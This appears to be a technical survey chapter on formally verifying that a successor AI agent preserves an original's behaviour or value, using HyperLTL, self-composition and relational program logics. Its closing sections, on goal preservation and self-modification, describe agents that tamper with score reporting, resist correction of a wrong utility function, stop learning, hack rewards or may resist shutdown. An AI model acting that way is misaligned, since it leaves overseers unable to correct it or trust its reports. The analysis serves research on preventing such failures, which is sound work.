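It remains to connect requests and answers. One way is to require that if the requests agree in every round, then so do the answers:

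G(x_π ↔ x_π′) → G(A_π ↔ A_π′)

A better way uses the operator W, "weak until". The formula φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. The requirement becomes

∀π. ∀π′. (orig_π ∧ succ_π′) → ((A_π ↔ A_π′) W ¬(x_π ↔ x_π′))

In words, for any run of the original and any run of the successor, their answers agree unless and until their requests differ.

Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) use the pattern with W for secrecy, with public inputs in place of requests. In their description, a difference in the public inputs "excuses" a difference in what the observer sees. Finkbeiner and Hahn note that the version with W is slightly stronger than the version with G. To see why, suppose that the original and the successor both receive y in round 1, and the original answers B while the successor answers A. From then on, the original's users send only x and the successor's users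 send only y. No run of the original has the same requests forever as a run of the successor, so the version with G is trivially true. The version with W is false because the answers already differ in round 1, when the requests are still the same.

T₁ satisfies the formula with W, since both versions use the same lookup table and can't disagree while their requests agree. T₂ violates it, as this pair of runs shows:

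| Round | Request in both runs | Original | Successor 2 | Answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | A | A | yes |
| 2 | y | B | A | no |

Other pairs do not violate the formula. If the original receives x, y and successor 2 receives x, x, their requests differ in round 2, so the formula places no further requirement on that pair. The quantifiers cover every pair, though, so the formula also compares each run of successor 2 with the original's run on the same requests.

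There is a real loophole when one of those runs is missing, as when y requests never reach successor 2. To close it, we can add the requirement that the successor may face any requests that the original may face:

∀π. ∃π′. orig_π → (succ_π′ ∧ G(x_π ↔ x_π′))

The formula for behaviour preservation compares the original's answer with the successor's in each round. It doesn't specify the right answers, so it needs no changes for a different original. If the original always answered A, successor 2 would satisfy the formula, as it should. The formula also works for the original that answers B in every even-numbered round. LTL can't express that policy without an odd/even marker in the state, but HyperLTL can compare the answers without expressing the policy.

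Comparing two executions requires the system to contain the original's runs, so someone must keep the original or a good model of it. For a single agent whose policy the designers know, the formal argument gives little reason to prefer this comparison to a fixed reference. HyperLTL has the advantage when the requirement must cover many originals, or when people can run the original but cannot write down its policy.

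The pattern with W can also make room for deliberate changes. Finkbeiner and colleagues add further excuses to it, for instance that a user has logged in and may now see protected data. Suppose the designers have corrected the successor's answer to y, and the state records their authorization. If we simply add the authorization to the excuses, the formula stops comparing the answers altogether once the authorization appears, so a correction to y would also permit wrong answers to x. It's safer to allow for the correction within each round. For this, we replace A_π ↔ A_π′ in the formula with

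(A_π ↔ A_π′) ∨ (y_π ∧ authorized_π′)

### When the original has several options

The formula with two universal quantifiers is too strict if the original may answer y with either A or B. After the same requests, some of its runs then contain A and others B, and no answer agrees with both, so even an exact copy of the original would fail. If both versions can receive every sequence of requests, the formula holds only if both are deterministic. Two runs of the original on the same requests must each agree with the successor's run on those requests, and so must agree with each other. The formula is then equivalent to what security researchers call "observational determinism", with the flag in the role of the secret.

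For agents with free choices, we can require only that every run of the successor have a match among the runs of the original:

∀π′. ∃π. succ_π′ → (orig_π ∧ G((x_π ↔ x_π′) ∧ (A_π ↔ A_π′)))

This means the successor never does anything the original couldn't have done in response to the same requests. It is the inclusion S ⊆ O again, except that O now comes from the system itself. Some security policies have the same form. For example, "noninference" requires every run to have a counterpart that looks the same to ordinary users but has dummy values in place of all the secret inputs.

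An exact copy of the original passes, and so does successor 2, as it did under inclusion. If we also want the successor to keep all the original's options, we can add the converse:

∀π. ∃π′. orig_π → (succ_π′ ∧ G((x_π ↔ x_π′) ∧ (A_π ↔ A_π′)))

Successor 2 fails the converse because none of its runs contains a B. This doesn't matter if the original was indifferent between the two answers. If the original kept B for urgent requests, as in the earlier example, the converse rules out a successor that can no longer answer B, but not one that still gives both answers and ignores urgency when choosing between them.

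Neither formula depends on how often an answer occurs. If the original answers y with B ninety-nine times in a hundred and the successor does so once in a million, both formulas can still be true. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work, and Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2023) lists probabilistic hyperproperties among the later extensions.

The requirement that every successor run have a match isn't a trace property either, as we can show with McLean's method. If we remove the trace in which the original answers B, the successor's run of B's no longer has a match. The union proof doesn't work here, because when we pool two systems, each successor run's match is also in the pool, so T_A ∪ T_B satisfies the requirement.

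### Replacement partway through a run

In all these formulas, the same version acts from the first round to the last. When an agent hands over to its successor partway through, it helps to introduce the second trace at that point. HyperCTL*, which Clarkson and colleagues present alongside HyperLTL, allows this because quantifiers can appear anywhere in a formula, and each new path starts from the current state of the path introduced just before it. HyperLTL is the part of HyperCTL* in which all the quantifiers come at the front.

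Let "choice" mark the states in which the agent may hand over to a successor. Then we can write

∀π. G( choice_π → ∀π′. X( (G orig_π ∧ G succ_π′) → ((A_π ↔ A_π′) W ¬(x_π ↔ x_π′)) ) )

Whenever a run reaches such a state, the comparison is between what would happen if the original agent stayed in charge and what would happen if the successor permanently took over at that point. Both continuations start from the same state of the agent and its environment.

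HyperLTL can imitate this if the traces record enough of the state, by comparing only pairs of traces that are identical up to the swap. In general, though, HyperCTL* can express more. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that makes two choices in a row. The first choice decides whether a variable will be 0 or 1, and the second does not affect the variable. They express this in HyperCTL* by introducing a second path after the first choice, and they state that no HyperLTL formula is equivalent. A HyperLTL formula quantifies over all its traces at the start, so it cannot require that two runs have already made the same choice if the traces don't record that choice.

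HyperLTL may not be the right tool for some comparisons. Clarkson and colleagues claimed that it can express everything that epistemic temporal logic can, which extends LTL with an operator for what an observer knows. Finkbeiner's survey reports a later finding that neither logic can express everything the other can, and that a stronger logic, HyperQPTL, can express everything in both. This could matter if the designers want to specify what users can work out about a replacement at each moment, as well as which answers they receive.

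## The view that a combined system makes the comparison an ordinary property

The HyperLTL formula for behaviour preservation needs two trace variables because the original and the successor act in different runs. Engineers can avoid this need by running both agents side by side and recording their states together. One run of the combined system then contains a run of each agent, and an ordinary LTL formula can compare them. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, take this approach to hyperproperties in general. They use TLA, a temporal logic whose tools engineers had already used in industry for two decades, whereas other researchers built new logics and tools. If the approach works for successor agents, comparing two executions may not require a new logic.

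### Running the agents together

Clarkson and Schneider define the product of two systems T and T′ as the set of traces

(t[0], t′[0]) (t[1], t′[1]) (t[2], t′[2]) …

where t is any trace of T, t′ is any trace of T′, and t[i] is the state of t at position i. Each state of the product is a pair of states. The product of a system with itself is its **self-composition**, T², and Tᵏ combines k copies in the same way.

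In the self-composition of the request-and-answer agent, each state has two flags, two requests and two answers. If we number the copies 1 and 2, the HyperLTL formula for behaviour preservation turns into an LTL formula:

(orig₁ ∧ succ₂) → ((A₁ ↔ A₂) W ¬(x₁ ↔ x₂))

The quantifiers over traces have gone, because both runs are now parts of one trace. We can simplify further by setting copy 1 to the original and copy 2 to the successor, and sending every request to both. The requests then always agree, so the comparison is an invariant:

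G(A₁ ↔ A₂)

Suppose copy 2 is successor 2 and the requests are x, x, y. If we write down the shared request and the two answers, the combined run begins

(x, A, A), (x, A, A), (y, B, A)

and the invariant fails at the first y. A model checker, which is a program that searches a system for violations of a formula, could report these three states as a counterexample. With successor 1 in its place, the invariant holds.

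### Claims that finitely many runs can refute

How far this method goes depends on how a requirement can fail. Clarkson and Schneider extend the distinction between safety and liveness to hyperproperties. For a set M of finite traces, write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is **hypersafety** if, for every T that violates it, there is a finite set M such that

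M ≤ T, and every T′ with M ≤ T′ also violates H.

The set M is the "bad thing", and any system that contains it violates H. If every violation of H can be shown with a set of at most k traces, H is **k-safety**. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the lifts of ordinary safety properties.

The version of behaviour preservation with W is 2-safety. For successor 2, the two runs on the requests x, y are enough to refute it. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, use the same pattern as their example for secrecy, where a violation consists of two runs with the same inputs so far and different outputs now. The version with G, which compares answers only if the requests agree forever, isn't even hypersafety. However much two finite runs disagree, their requests might still differ later, which would make the formula true of them.

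Some hypersafety requirements need more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares and sometimes outputs a share. The requirement that the system never output all k shares across all its runs is k-safety. Requiring this for every k at once is hypersafety but isn't k-safety for any k, so no fixed number of copies is enough to check it.

A hyperproperty is **hyperliveness** if we can extend every finite set of finite traces to a system that satisfies it. The limit on the mean response time over all executions is an example, since adding a run with many quick responses can always bring the mean within the limit. Another example is the requirement that every run of the successor match one of the original's runs, because we can always add the missing match. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety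 and a hyperliveness hyperproperty.

They also prove that every hypersafety requirement, like every trace property, still holds after some of a system's traces are removed. A proof of behaviour preservation therefore remains valid if engineers later take away some of the agents' options.

### Why the product gives the right verdict

Clarkson and Schneider's Theorem 2 states that for every k-safety hyperproperty K there is a safety property P such that, for every system T,

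T ∈ K exactly when Tᵏ ⊆ P.

We can construct P in three steps:

1. Collect every set of at most k finite traces that refutes K.
2. Line up the traces in each set to form a single finite trace of k-tuples. If there are fewer than k traces, repeat one, and if some are shorter than others, pad them.
3. Let P contain every infinite trace of k-tuples that doesn't begin with one of these combined traces.

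P is a safety property, because a trace that begins with a refutation is outside P however it continues. If T violates K, then T contains traces that begin with some refuting set, and combining them step by step gives a trace of Tᵏ outside P. Conversely, any trace of Tᵏ outside P splits into traces of T that begin with a refuting set, so T violates K. For behaviour preservation, k is 2, and the LTL formula with W defines a suitable P.

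The method also covers some requirements that aren't k-safety. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes the same reduction for any HyperLTL formula whose quantifiers are all universal, including the version with G. A model checker can evaluate that version on T² because the product contains whole infinite runs, although the resulting property of the product isn't a safety property.

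### Proofs about two programs

Self-composition began as a way to prove secrecy. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) run a program P and then a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name. P is secure if the public variables of P and P′ agree at the end whenever they agree at the start, whatever the secret variables were. Terauchi and Aiken (2005) extended the method to 2-safety properties, which they defined informally as those that two finite traces can refute. Their version is for deterministic programs and ignores runs that never end, so, unlike Theorem 2, it wouldn't apply to an agent that answers requests forever.

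The two programs need not be copies of each other. Benton's *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* (2004) interprets program properties as relations instead of predicates, and uses this to prove that optimizing transformations are correct. An optimized program is a simple kind of successor, since it should do the same thing as the old program in a different way.

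Ordinary Hoare logic proves statements of the form {P} c {Q}, meaning that if P holds before program c runs, Q holds when it finishes. In **relational Hoare logic**, which grew out of Benton's work, a statement concerns two programs:

{R} c₁ ~ c₂ {S}

If the relation R holds between their variables beforehand, S holds between them when both have finished.

A small proof of this kind uses the original program from the section on counting and its successor. The original answers B in every even-numbered round and uses its lookup table in odd-numbered rounds. It counts the rounds in a variable n, which the successor replaces with a single bit b. Both programs receive the same request r and run once per round.

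| Original (n starts at 0) | Successor (b starts at 0) |
|---|---|
| n := n + 1 | b := 1 − b |
| if n is even, a₁ := B | if b = 0, a₂ := B |
| otherwise, a₁ := table(r) | otherwise, a₂ := table(r) |

With n mod 2 for the remainder when we divide n by 2, we want to show

{b = n mod 2} original ~ successor {b = n mod 2 and a₁ = a₂}

1. Suppose b = n mod 2 before the round. Adding 1 to n changes its remainder from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The successor's first line does the same to b, so the relation still holds.
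2. It follows that n is even exactly when b = 0, so both programs take the same branch.
3. If they take the first branch, both answer B. Otherwise, both look up the same request in the same table. Either way, a₁ = a₂.
4. Neither branch changes n or b, so b = n mod 2 at the end of the round.

Before the first round, n and b are both 0, so the relation holds there too. By induction, the answers agree in every round.

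The proof never uses the contents of the table, so it covers every original of this form at once. We could instead have proved exactly what each program computes and compared the results. D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer give the general objection that full correctness is usually much stronger than the comparison requires, and so harder to prove.

The relation b = n mod 2 is a *coupling relation*. *A Relational Program Logic with Data Abstraction and Dynamic Framing* (Banerjee, Nagasamudram and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 1972 paper by Tony Hoare on replacing the way a program module stores its data. The proof links the hidden state of the new implementation to that of the old one and shows that every operation maintains the link. A successor that behaves the same but has a different memory layout is a case of this kind. Finding the relation is easy for a counter and a bit but may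 be very hard for two trained agents.

A **product program** turns a relational proof into an ordinary one by merging the two programs. In the example, the merged program updates n and b, asserts that the two tests have the same result, and then runs the chosen branch for both. *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products* (Yavuz, 2026) gives the general rules for two copies of one program. The rules duplicate every variable and assignment, and they add a check to each "if" or loop that its condition has the same value in both copies.

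Merging two programs line by line works well when they have similar structure. If the successor's code looks nothing like the original's, we can still run one after the other, as Barthe and colleagues did. But at the point where the successor starts, the proof then has to describe everything the original has computed, which comes close to the full correctness proof we hoped to avoid.

Yavuz studies differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what a randomized program publishes. When the data change slightly, the probability of any set of outputs may grow by a factor of at most e^ε. The HyperLTL formulas can't express this comparison of probabilities. The product replaces each random draw with an arbitrary value that both copies share, and a counter adds up ε times the difference between the exact numbers to which the copies would have added noise. By a 2014 theorem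 of Barthe and colleagues, the program is private if the copies always end with equal outputs and the counter never exceeds ε. A claim about probabilities can therefore be proved as an invariant of the product. Yavuz compares a program with itself on two inputs, but a similar counter might help to show that a successor gives each answer about as often as the original did.

Programmers often have to compare old and new versions of a program. Hillel Wayne's blog post *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* includes among its examples of hyperproperties "was this a safe refactoring" and whether a program still gives the output it gave ten commits ago. Regression tests check whether the outputs match for selected inputs. *Regression verification* is meant to prove that they match for all inputs, typically by relating the two versions in one of the ways above. For an agent, the designers would keep the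 old version and prove that the new one agrees with it.

### Duplicated variables in TLA+

Wayne's post shows how people do this in TLA+, a standard specification language that builds on TLA. A TLA+ specification describes which single sequences of states a system allows, so Wayne says "you can't" specify a hyperproperty in it. He gets around this by writing a second specification, in which each run represents a pair of runs of the first.

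In Wayne's example, two threads each try to add 1 to a shared counter x, which starts at 0. Each thread reads x into a temporary variable, then writes back that value plus 1. If both threads read x before either writes, the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. Suppose we require only that the counter always end at the same number. Wayne imports the specification twice, once with variables x1, pc1 and tmp1 and once with x2, pc2 and tmp2, lets both copies take steps together, and uses the model checker to check whether x1 and x2 eventually become equal and stay equal. It finds a run that ends with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. He warns that running the copies in parallel is this simple only because they share no variables and always finish.

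Lamport and Schneider show that the technique can also handle "there exists". In TLA, the system itself is a formula, so a requirement can include a further copy of the system. Let P(v) mean that the variables v follow a possible run of the system. We can then write the claim that every successor run has a match as

P(v₁) ∧ succ(v₁) ⇒ ∃v₂: P(v₂) ∧ orig(v₂) ∧ G(v₁ and v₂ have the same request and answer)

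To prove it, we look for a refinement mapping, here a rule that computes the variables v₂ from the current values of v₁. Suppose the original may answer y with either A or B and successor 2 always answers A. The mapping copies the request and the answer and sets the flag to "original". The proof also requires that the original could have taken each of these steps, which it could because A is among its options for both requests. Apart from some that involve probability, all the published hyperproperties that Lamport and Schneider found have this form, with every "for all" before every "there exists". This is good evidence that existing tools are enough in practice, though it comes mostly from computer security.

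### Choosing the matching run

A refinement mapping determines the original's next state from the present alone, but sometimes the right choice depends on the future. Coenen and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which one player builds the successor's run state by state and the other must build a matching run of the original. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, that strategy produces a match for every successor run. Given a strategy, only a universal claim remains, which a model checker can check on the product. Coenen and colleagues also show how to search for strategies automatically.

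Every successor run can have a match in the original even when the second player has no winning strategy. Suppose the original decides at the start of each run whether to answer every y with A or every y with B. The successor waits until the first y to decide, and then gives the same answer for the rest of the run. Every successor run has a match, because the original could have chosen the same answer at the start. But the second player must choose in round 1. If the run starts with x, the second player has to choose before the successor has answered any y, and the first player can then choose the other answer.

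A **prophecy variable** supplies the missing information. We add a variable p to the successor's run, which has no effect on what the agent does and guesses whether the next y will get the answer B. The second player picks habit B if p is true in round 1, and habit A otherwise. The new requirement demands a match only if the guesses are right:

G(p ↔ (¬y U (y ∧ B))) → G(the requests and answers match)

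Coenen and colleagues prove that a system satisfies the new requirement exactly when it satisfies the old one. This holds only if the guess is about the successor's run alone. If it were also about the original's run, the second player could win by making the guess wrong.

Their method is still incomplete, because a temporal formula can't express every useful guess. In their counterexample, the right choice depends on whether something will stop happening in an even-numbered or an odd-numbered position, and LTL can't count in this way. They report that this never caused a problem in their experiments. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) removes this limit by allowing any guess that a finite automaton can check, including guesses about odd and even positions. With enough of these guesses, a winning strategy exists whenever the "for all, there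 exists" claim is true, and the paper gives an algorithm that generates them.

*Prophecies all the Way* (2025) goes beyond this form, providing a complete game for HyperLTL formulas that switch between "for all" and "there exists" any number of times. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) points out that the prophecies and winning strategies together form a certificate that is easy to check. The developers of a successor could give this certificate to others, who wouldn't have to repeat the search.

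These results apply to systems with finitely many states. For such systems, the product can handle the HyperLTL formulas for both deterministic originals and originals with free choices.

### A property of the pair

The product, like the HyperLTL formula, requires someone to keep the original or a good model of it. The designers also have to decide where the copies' inputs come from. Sending the same requests to both assumes that users would ask the same things whichever agent answered. If each copy instead has its own simulated users, the requests may soon differ, and the formula with W then stops comparing the answers.

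Theorem 2 may seem to contradict the earlier proof that no trace property expresses behaviour preservation, which pooled T_A, where every answer is A, with T_B, where every answer is B. The explanation is that the product of a union contains more than the union of the products:

| System | Traces | Pairs of traces in its self-composition |
|---|---|---|
| T_A | 2 | 4 |
| T_B | 2 | 4 |
| T_A ∪ T_B | 4 | 16 |

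Eight of the sixteen pairs are new. They combine a trace from T_A with one from T_B, and they include the pair in which the original answers A and the successor answers B. P is a trace property that T_A² and T_B² both satisfy, but this pair, which is in neither set, violates it.

The product therefore changes what we specify from the successor to a pair of agents. A successor run of A, A, A, … is acceptable if the original also answers A and unacceptable if it answers B, so the run by itself neither satisfies nor violates P. If the original is a known deterministic policy f, we can calculate its answers from the requests and return to the trace property P_f. Otherwise, the monitor needs both agents' answers, so someone must run the original alongside the successor.

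## The view that results matter rather than matching behaviour

Under all the requirements so far, the successor must give answers that the original gave or could have given. But people usually replace an agent because they want a better one, and a better agent will sometimes answer differently. If the original plays chess badly, a successor that preserves its behaviour must also play badly. On this view, the successor should preserve the quality of the results, judged by the original's goal.

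How much a successor's behaviour differs from the original's is also a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Strict behaviour preservation rules out every difference, but testers may have to settle for a weaker standard, such as agreement on 99.9% of requests. Suppose the original gains 1 point on each request, and the successor gives the same answers except on one request in a thousand, where it loses 2,000 points. The successor averages (999 − 2,000)/1,000, or about −1 point per request. A test of behaviour can therefore reject a successor that improves on the original and pass one that makes rare but serious mistakes.

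### Matched runs and averages

We could require the successor to score at least as well as the original on every run when both receive the same requests. Or we could require only that its average score over all runs be at least as high. For example, suppose each run has one request, either x or y. The original scores 0.8 on both, and the successor scores 0.9 on x and 0.5 on y.

| Share of x requests | Original's average | Successor's average | At least as good on average? | At least as good on every matched run? |
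|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.86 | yes | no |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | no | no |

In the first row, the successor's average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Its average equals the original's when x makes up 75% of the requests. The successor fails the matched-run comparison in both rows because it does worse than the original on every y request.

The matched-run comparison does not require knowing how common each request is. If the successor passes, it is a safe replacement whatever users send. But few improvements help on every request, and a successor that does much better on almost all of them would still fail if it did slightly worse on one.

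Comparing averages allows such trade-offs, and it requires knowing how often each kind of request occurs. A successor that passed when x made up 90% of the requests becomes a bad replacement if users' habits change and the share falls below 75%. The comparison also requires scores that reflect how bad each failure is. If a wrong answer to y would be a disaster, a score of 0.5 is far too high, and the average won't show the problem.

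### Averages and finite evidence

The average comparison is like the limit on mean response time, with scores in place of response times. Both are hyperliveness properties. No finite set of bad runs can refute either one, because the system may contain good runs that offset the bad ones.

Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on the maximum response time in each execution would be an ordinary safety property. The corresponding requirement for agents is a minimum score on each request. A minimum of 0.8 guarantees that the successor's average is no lower than the original's, but the successor in the example fails it even when its average is 0.86. If the minimum is 0.5, the successor passes even when its average is 0.70.

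Unlike mean response time, expected utility weights each run by its probability, and a plain set of traces doesn't contain probabilities. Both rows of the table describe the same set of traces, but the average comparison succeeds in one and fails in the other, so no requirement on that set can express that comparison. The designers have to put the probabilities into the states, and Clarkson and Schneider confirm that trace sets can encode probabilistic systems.

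Using probabilities also avoids a problem with the mean. Clarkson and Schneider point out that the mean of infinitely many response times needs a further definition, and that for some sets it doesn't exist. The discounted score of a run lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so it has an expected value.

Once the states contain the probabilities, finite evidence can refute the claim after all. In the second row, the four one-request runs and their probabilities are enough to calculate both averages. For longer runs, Everitt and colleagues show that everything after the first n steps can change the discounted score by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the first 50 steps determine the score to within about 0.05, out of a maximum of 10. But with two possible requests there are 2⁵⁰ (over a quadrillion) sequences of that length, so the result is mostly of theoretical interest. If nobody knows the probabilities,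 the earlier conclusion still holds.

### What the logics can express

HyperLTL can express a strict form of the matched-run comparison. If there are finitely many possible scores, we can take the formula for behaviour preservation and replace "the answers agree" with "the successor's score is at least as high":

∀π. ∀π′. (orig_π ∧ succ_π′) → ((score_π ≤ score_π′) W ¬(x_π ↔ x_π′))

This compares the scores in each round. HyperLTL has no arithmetic for adding them up, so a successor can't make up for a small loss in one round with a large gain in the next unless the designers put a running total into the state. The obstacle to averaging over runs is more basic. A HyperLTL formula is true or false of a set of traces, so it has the same truth value for both rows of the table.

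*Reasoning About Quality in Hyperproperties*, by Graepler, Monmege and Talbot, extends HyperLTL by letting formulas take values between 0 and 1. "For all" then takes the lowest value that any trace gives (strictly, the infimum), and "there exists" takes the highest. Formulas can also combine values using functions such as weighted sums.

To apply this to the example, let s be the original's score and s′ the successor's, and define

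f(s, s′) = (1 + s′ − s)/2

A value of 0.5 means that the successor does exactly as well. On x, f is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, and on y it is (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35. The formula

∀π. ∀π′. (orig_π ∧ succ_π′ ∧ (x_π ↔ x_π′)) → f(score_π, score_π′)

therefore has the value 0.35, however common each request is. Pairs of runs with different requests don't affect the result, because the implication gives them the value 1. Designers who could tolerate a loss of 0.1 on any request would require a value of at least 0.45, and this successor would fail.

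This still compares matched runs, but it measures the worst loss instead of forbidding all loss. Graepler and colleagues prove that each formula of this logic can take only finitely many values when the system has finitely many weights, and that the logic is no more expressive than HyperLTL. They also define a second logic with discounting, in which a formula's value depends on how soon something happens. The weights in a state can be probabilities. In one of their examples, a formula gives the smallest probability, over all pairs of traces and all steps, that two traces agree on a public value. But the quantifiers still pick out the worst pair of runs and don't average over all pairs.

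For the average comparison, we need a probabilistic hyperlogic, which can compare the probabilities of events in different parts of a system. Suppose a score of 0.8 means that the answer satisfies the user 80% of the time. The requirement is then

P(satisfied, given the successor) ≥ P(satisfied, given the original)

If the scores measure degrees of success, the logic also needs expected values.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

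The average comparison is close to what a rational agent would calculate if it could choose its own successor. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation applies this calculation to a change of goal. The agent judges the future by its current goal, and a version with a different goal would usually do worse by that goal.

The same reasoning lets the agent change its behaviour. If the original in the example expects 90% of requests to be x, it will hand over to the successor, because 0.86 is more than 0.80, but if it expects 50%, it will refuse.

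The argument depends on two assumptions, that the agent foresees how a modification will affect its later actions and that it judges the results by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues show what happens if either is false.

### Three ways to value a modification

In their model, an action a includes the choice of the next policy or utility function. After a history h, the agent values the action by what it expects from the next percept e and everything that follows:

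Q(h, a) = expected value of [ u(h, a, e) + γ · V(h, a, e) ]

Here u scores the current step and V is the value of the future. They define three kinds of agent, which use this formula differently:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after the action.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and calculates V as if its current policy would stay in charge.
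- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and calculates V for the policy that the action puts in charge.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect for the chess agent that can replace its utility function with the constant 1. Let γ be 0.9. By the original goal, the agent earns 0.5 per move in ordinary play and 0.1 per move after the replacement, because it no longer cares about chess. The agent is about to make an ordinary move and can replace its utility function at the same time.

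| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | keeps it |

Ordinary play is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after the change, which adds up to 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, no policy is better than switching to the constant function in any environment. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it assumes it will keep playing as before. Only the realistic agent uses the original goal to evaluate what will actually happen, which is one more ordinary move followed by careless play, worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

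The hedonistic agent's failure could be the more dangerous one. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and may be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues think designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they assume that its actions can affect only the outside world.

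### Why realistic agents make harmless changes

By the main theorem, a realistic agent whose first policy π₁ is optimal adopts only policies that do equally well by its first utility function, on the histories it actually reaches. The proof is by induction:

1. The first action is optimal, because π₁ chose it.
2. Suppose the action at step t is optimal. It has two parts, a world action and a next policy.
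3. Suppose the next policy would act suboptimally after some percept e′. The agent could have taken the same world action and named π₁ as the next policy.
4. That choice would have been at least as good after every percept, and strictly better after e′.
5. The agent believes that every percept has some chance of occurring, so the alternative has a strictly higher expected value. This contradicts step 2.

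Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with proving an earlier version of the theorem, in which at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That result is weaker than it sounds because it also holds for ignorant agents, which may still adopt a terrible policy. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, however they choose between equally good actions.

The agent's utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification for this to work. The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the environment depend on which modifications the agent has made. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some modifications are useful, such as those that make the program faster, and it would be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful ones.

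The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and always finds the best action. Its expected values are calculated from the agent's own beliefs. If the original agent believes that 90% of requests are x when the true share is 50%, it will hand over to the successor expecting to gain 0.06 per request, but it will lose 0.10 on average. So the theorem guarantees that values are preserved according to the agent's beliefs, and they are actually preserved only if those beliefs are accurate enough.

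Even with accurate beliefs, a realistic chess agent might tamper with the program that reports the score, since this changes what it perceives but not its goal. It will also resist correction if the designers gave it the wrong utility function. If designers want an agent to learn a better goal over time, it may modify itself to stop learning, and if they want it to explore, it may stop exploring. These problems can occur even when value preservation succeeds, so they are reasons to doubt that we always want it.

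### Agents that reason imperfectly

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek and colleagues therefore consider an *ε-optimizer*, whose choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted value. If it can't modify itself, its policy stays within ε of the best possible in every situation. If it can, only the first policy needs to meet this standard at the start, and the loss in expected future value at step t can be as large as

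min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

To see why, suppose the agent will lose an amount δ of future value at step t. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γᵗ⁻¹δ. The first policy allows the loss as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, so the largest δ it allows grows with t.

They also study agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. Here are the largest losses that their formulas allow when γ is 0.9 and the error is 0.01, out of a maximum value of 10:

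| Step | Imperfect optimization | Wrong utility function | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 31 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 51 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

An error of 0.01 means something different in each column, so the sizes aren't comparable, but only the numbers in the first column grow. An agent that optimizes perfectly won't choose a successor that looks worse to it, so self-modification doesn't make its mistakes about the world or its goal worse. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

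Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the limit. With the numbers in the table, it does its job perfectly for 66 steps, each time naming a slightly different policy for the next step. From step 67 on, it does nothing useful. Measured at step 1, this plan loses less than 0.01, because the steps after 66 count for so little.

Whether this agent fails to preserve value depends on when we judge it. The loss is never more than ε when measured by the original's discounted utility function as it stood at the start. Tětek and colleagues object that designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead is too hard, and that they care just as much about the later years. The original's stated goal may therefore already differ from what its designers want, and self-modification makes the difference harmful.

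The limit applies to expected loss, so it allows rare disasters. Suppose some percept has a probability of ε(1 − γ), or one in a thousand with these numbers. A successor that loses all future value after that percept would fail the matched-run comparison, but its expected loss would still be less than ε.

Tětek and colleagues also make a small correction to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. They say it holds only "almost surely", meaning that any exceptions have probability zero. The correction seems to make no difference under the two papers' definitions, because both require the agent to give every percept a positive probability. The larger limitation is that their own results describe worst cases. They don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this, and their model leaves out human operators who could step in and correct the agent.

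### Scoring an update before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent learns to collect reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The agents learn by reinforcement learning from stored *transitions*, each of which records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The method treats every new transition as a possible self-modification:

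1. Copy the agent twice. Train one copy with the new transition and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
2. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. Estimate their average scores with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. Store the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

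To save time, the agent skips the comparison when the reward is close to what its model predicted.

This is an average comparison that uses matching to reduce noise, and it needs both branches. Opryshko and colleagues first tried comparing the updated copy with the agent as it was, but the copy sometimes won only because it had trained for longer. Checking after every small training step doesn't work either, because by the time the agent's behaviour changes, its value function has already changed to favour the new behaviour.

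Each comparison has a proven guarantee. If the estimated scores are always within ε of the true ones, accepting a transition lowers the true score by at most 2ε compared with training without it, and the method never rejects a transition that would raise the true score by more than 2ε.

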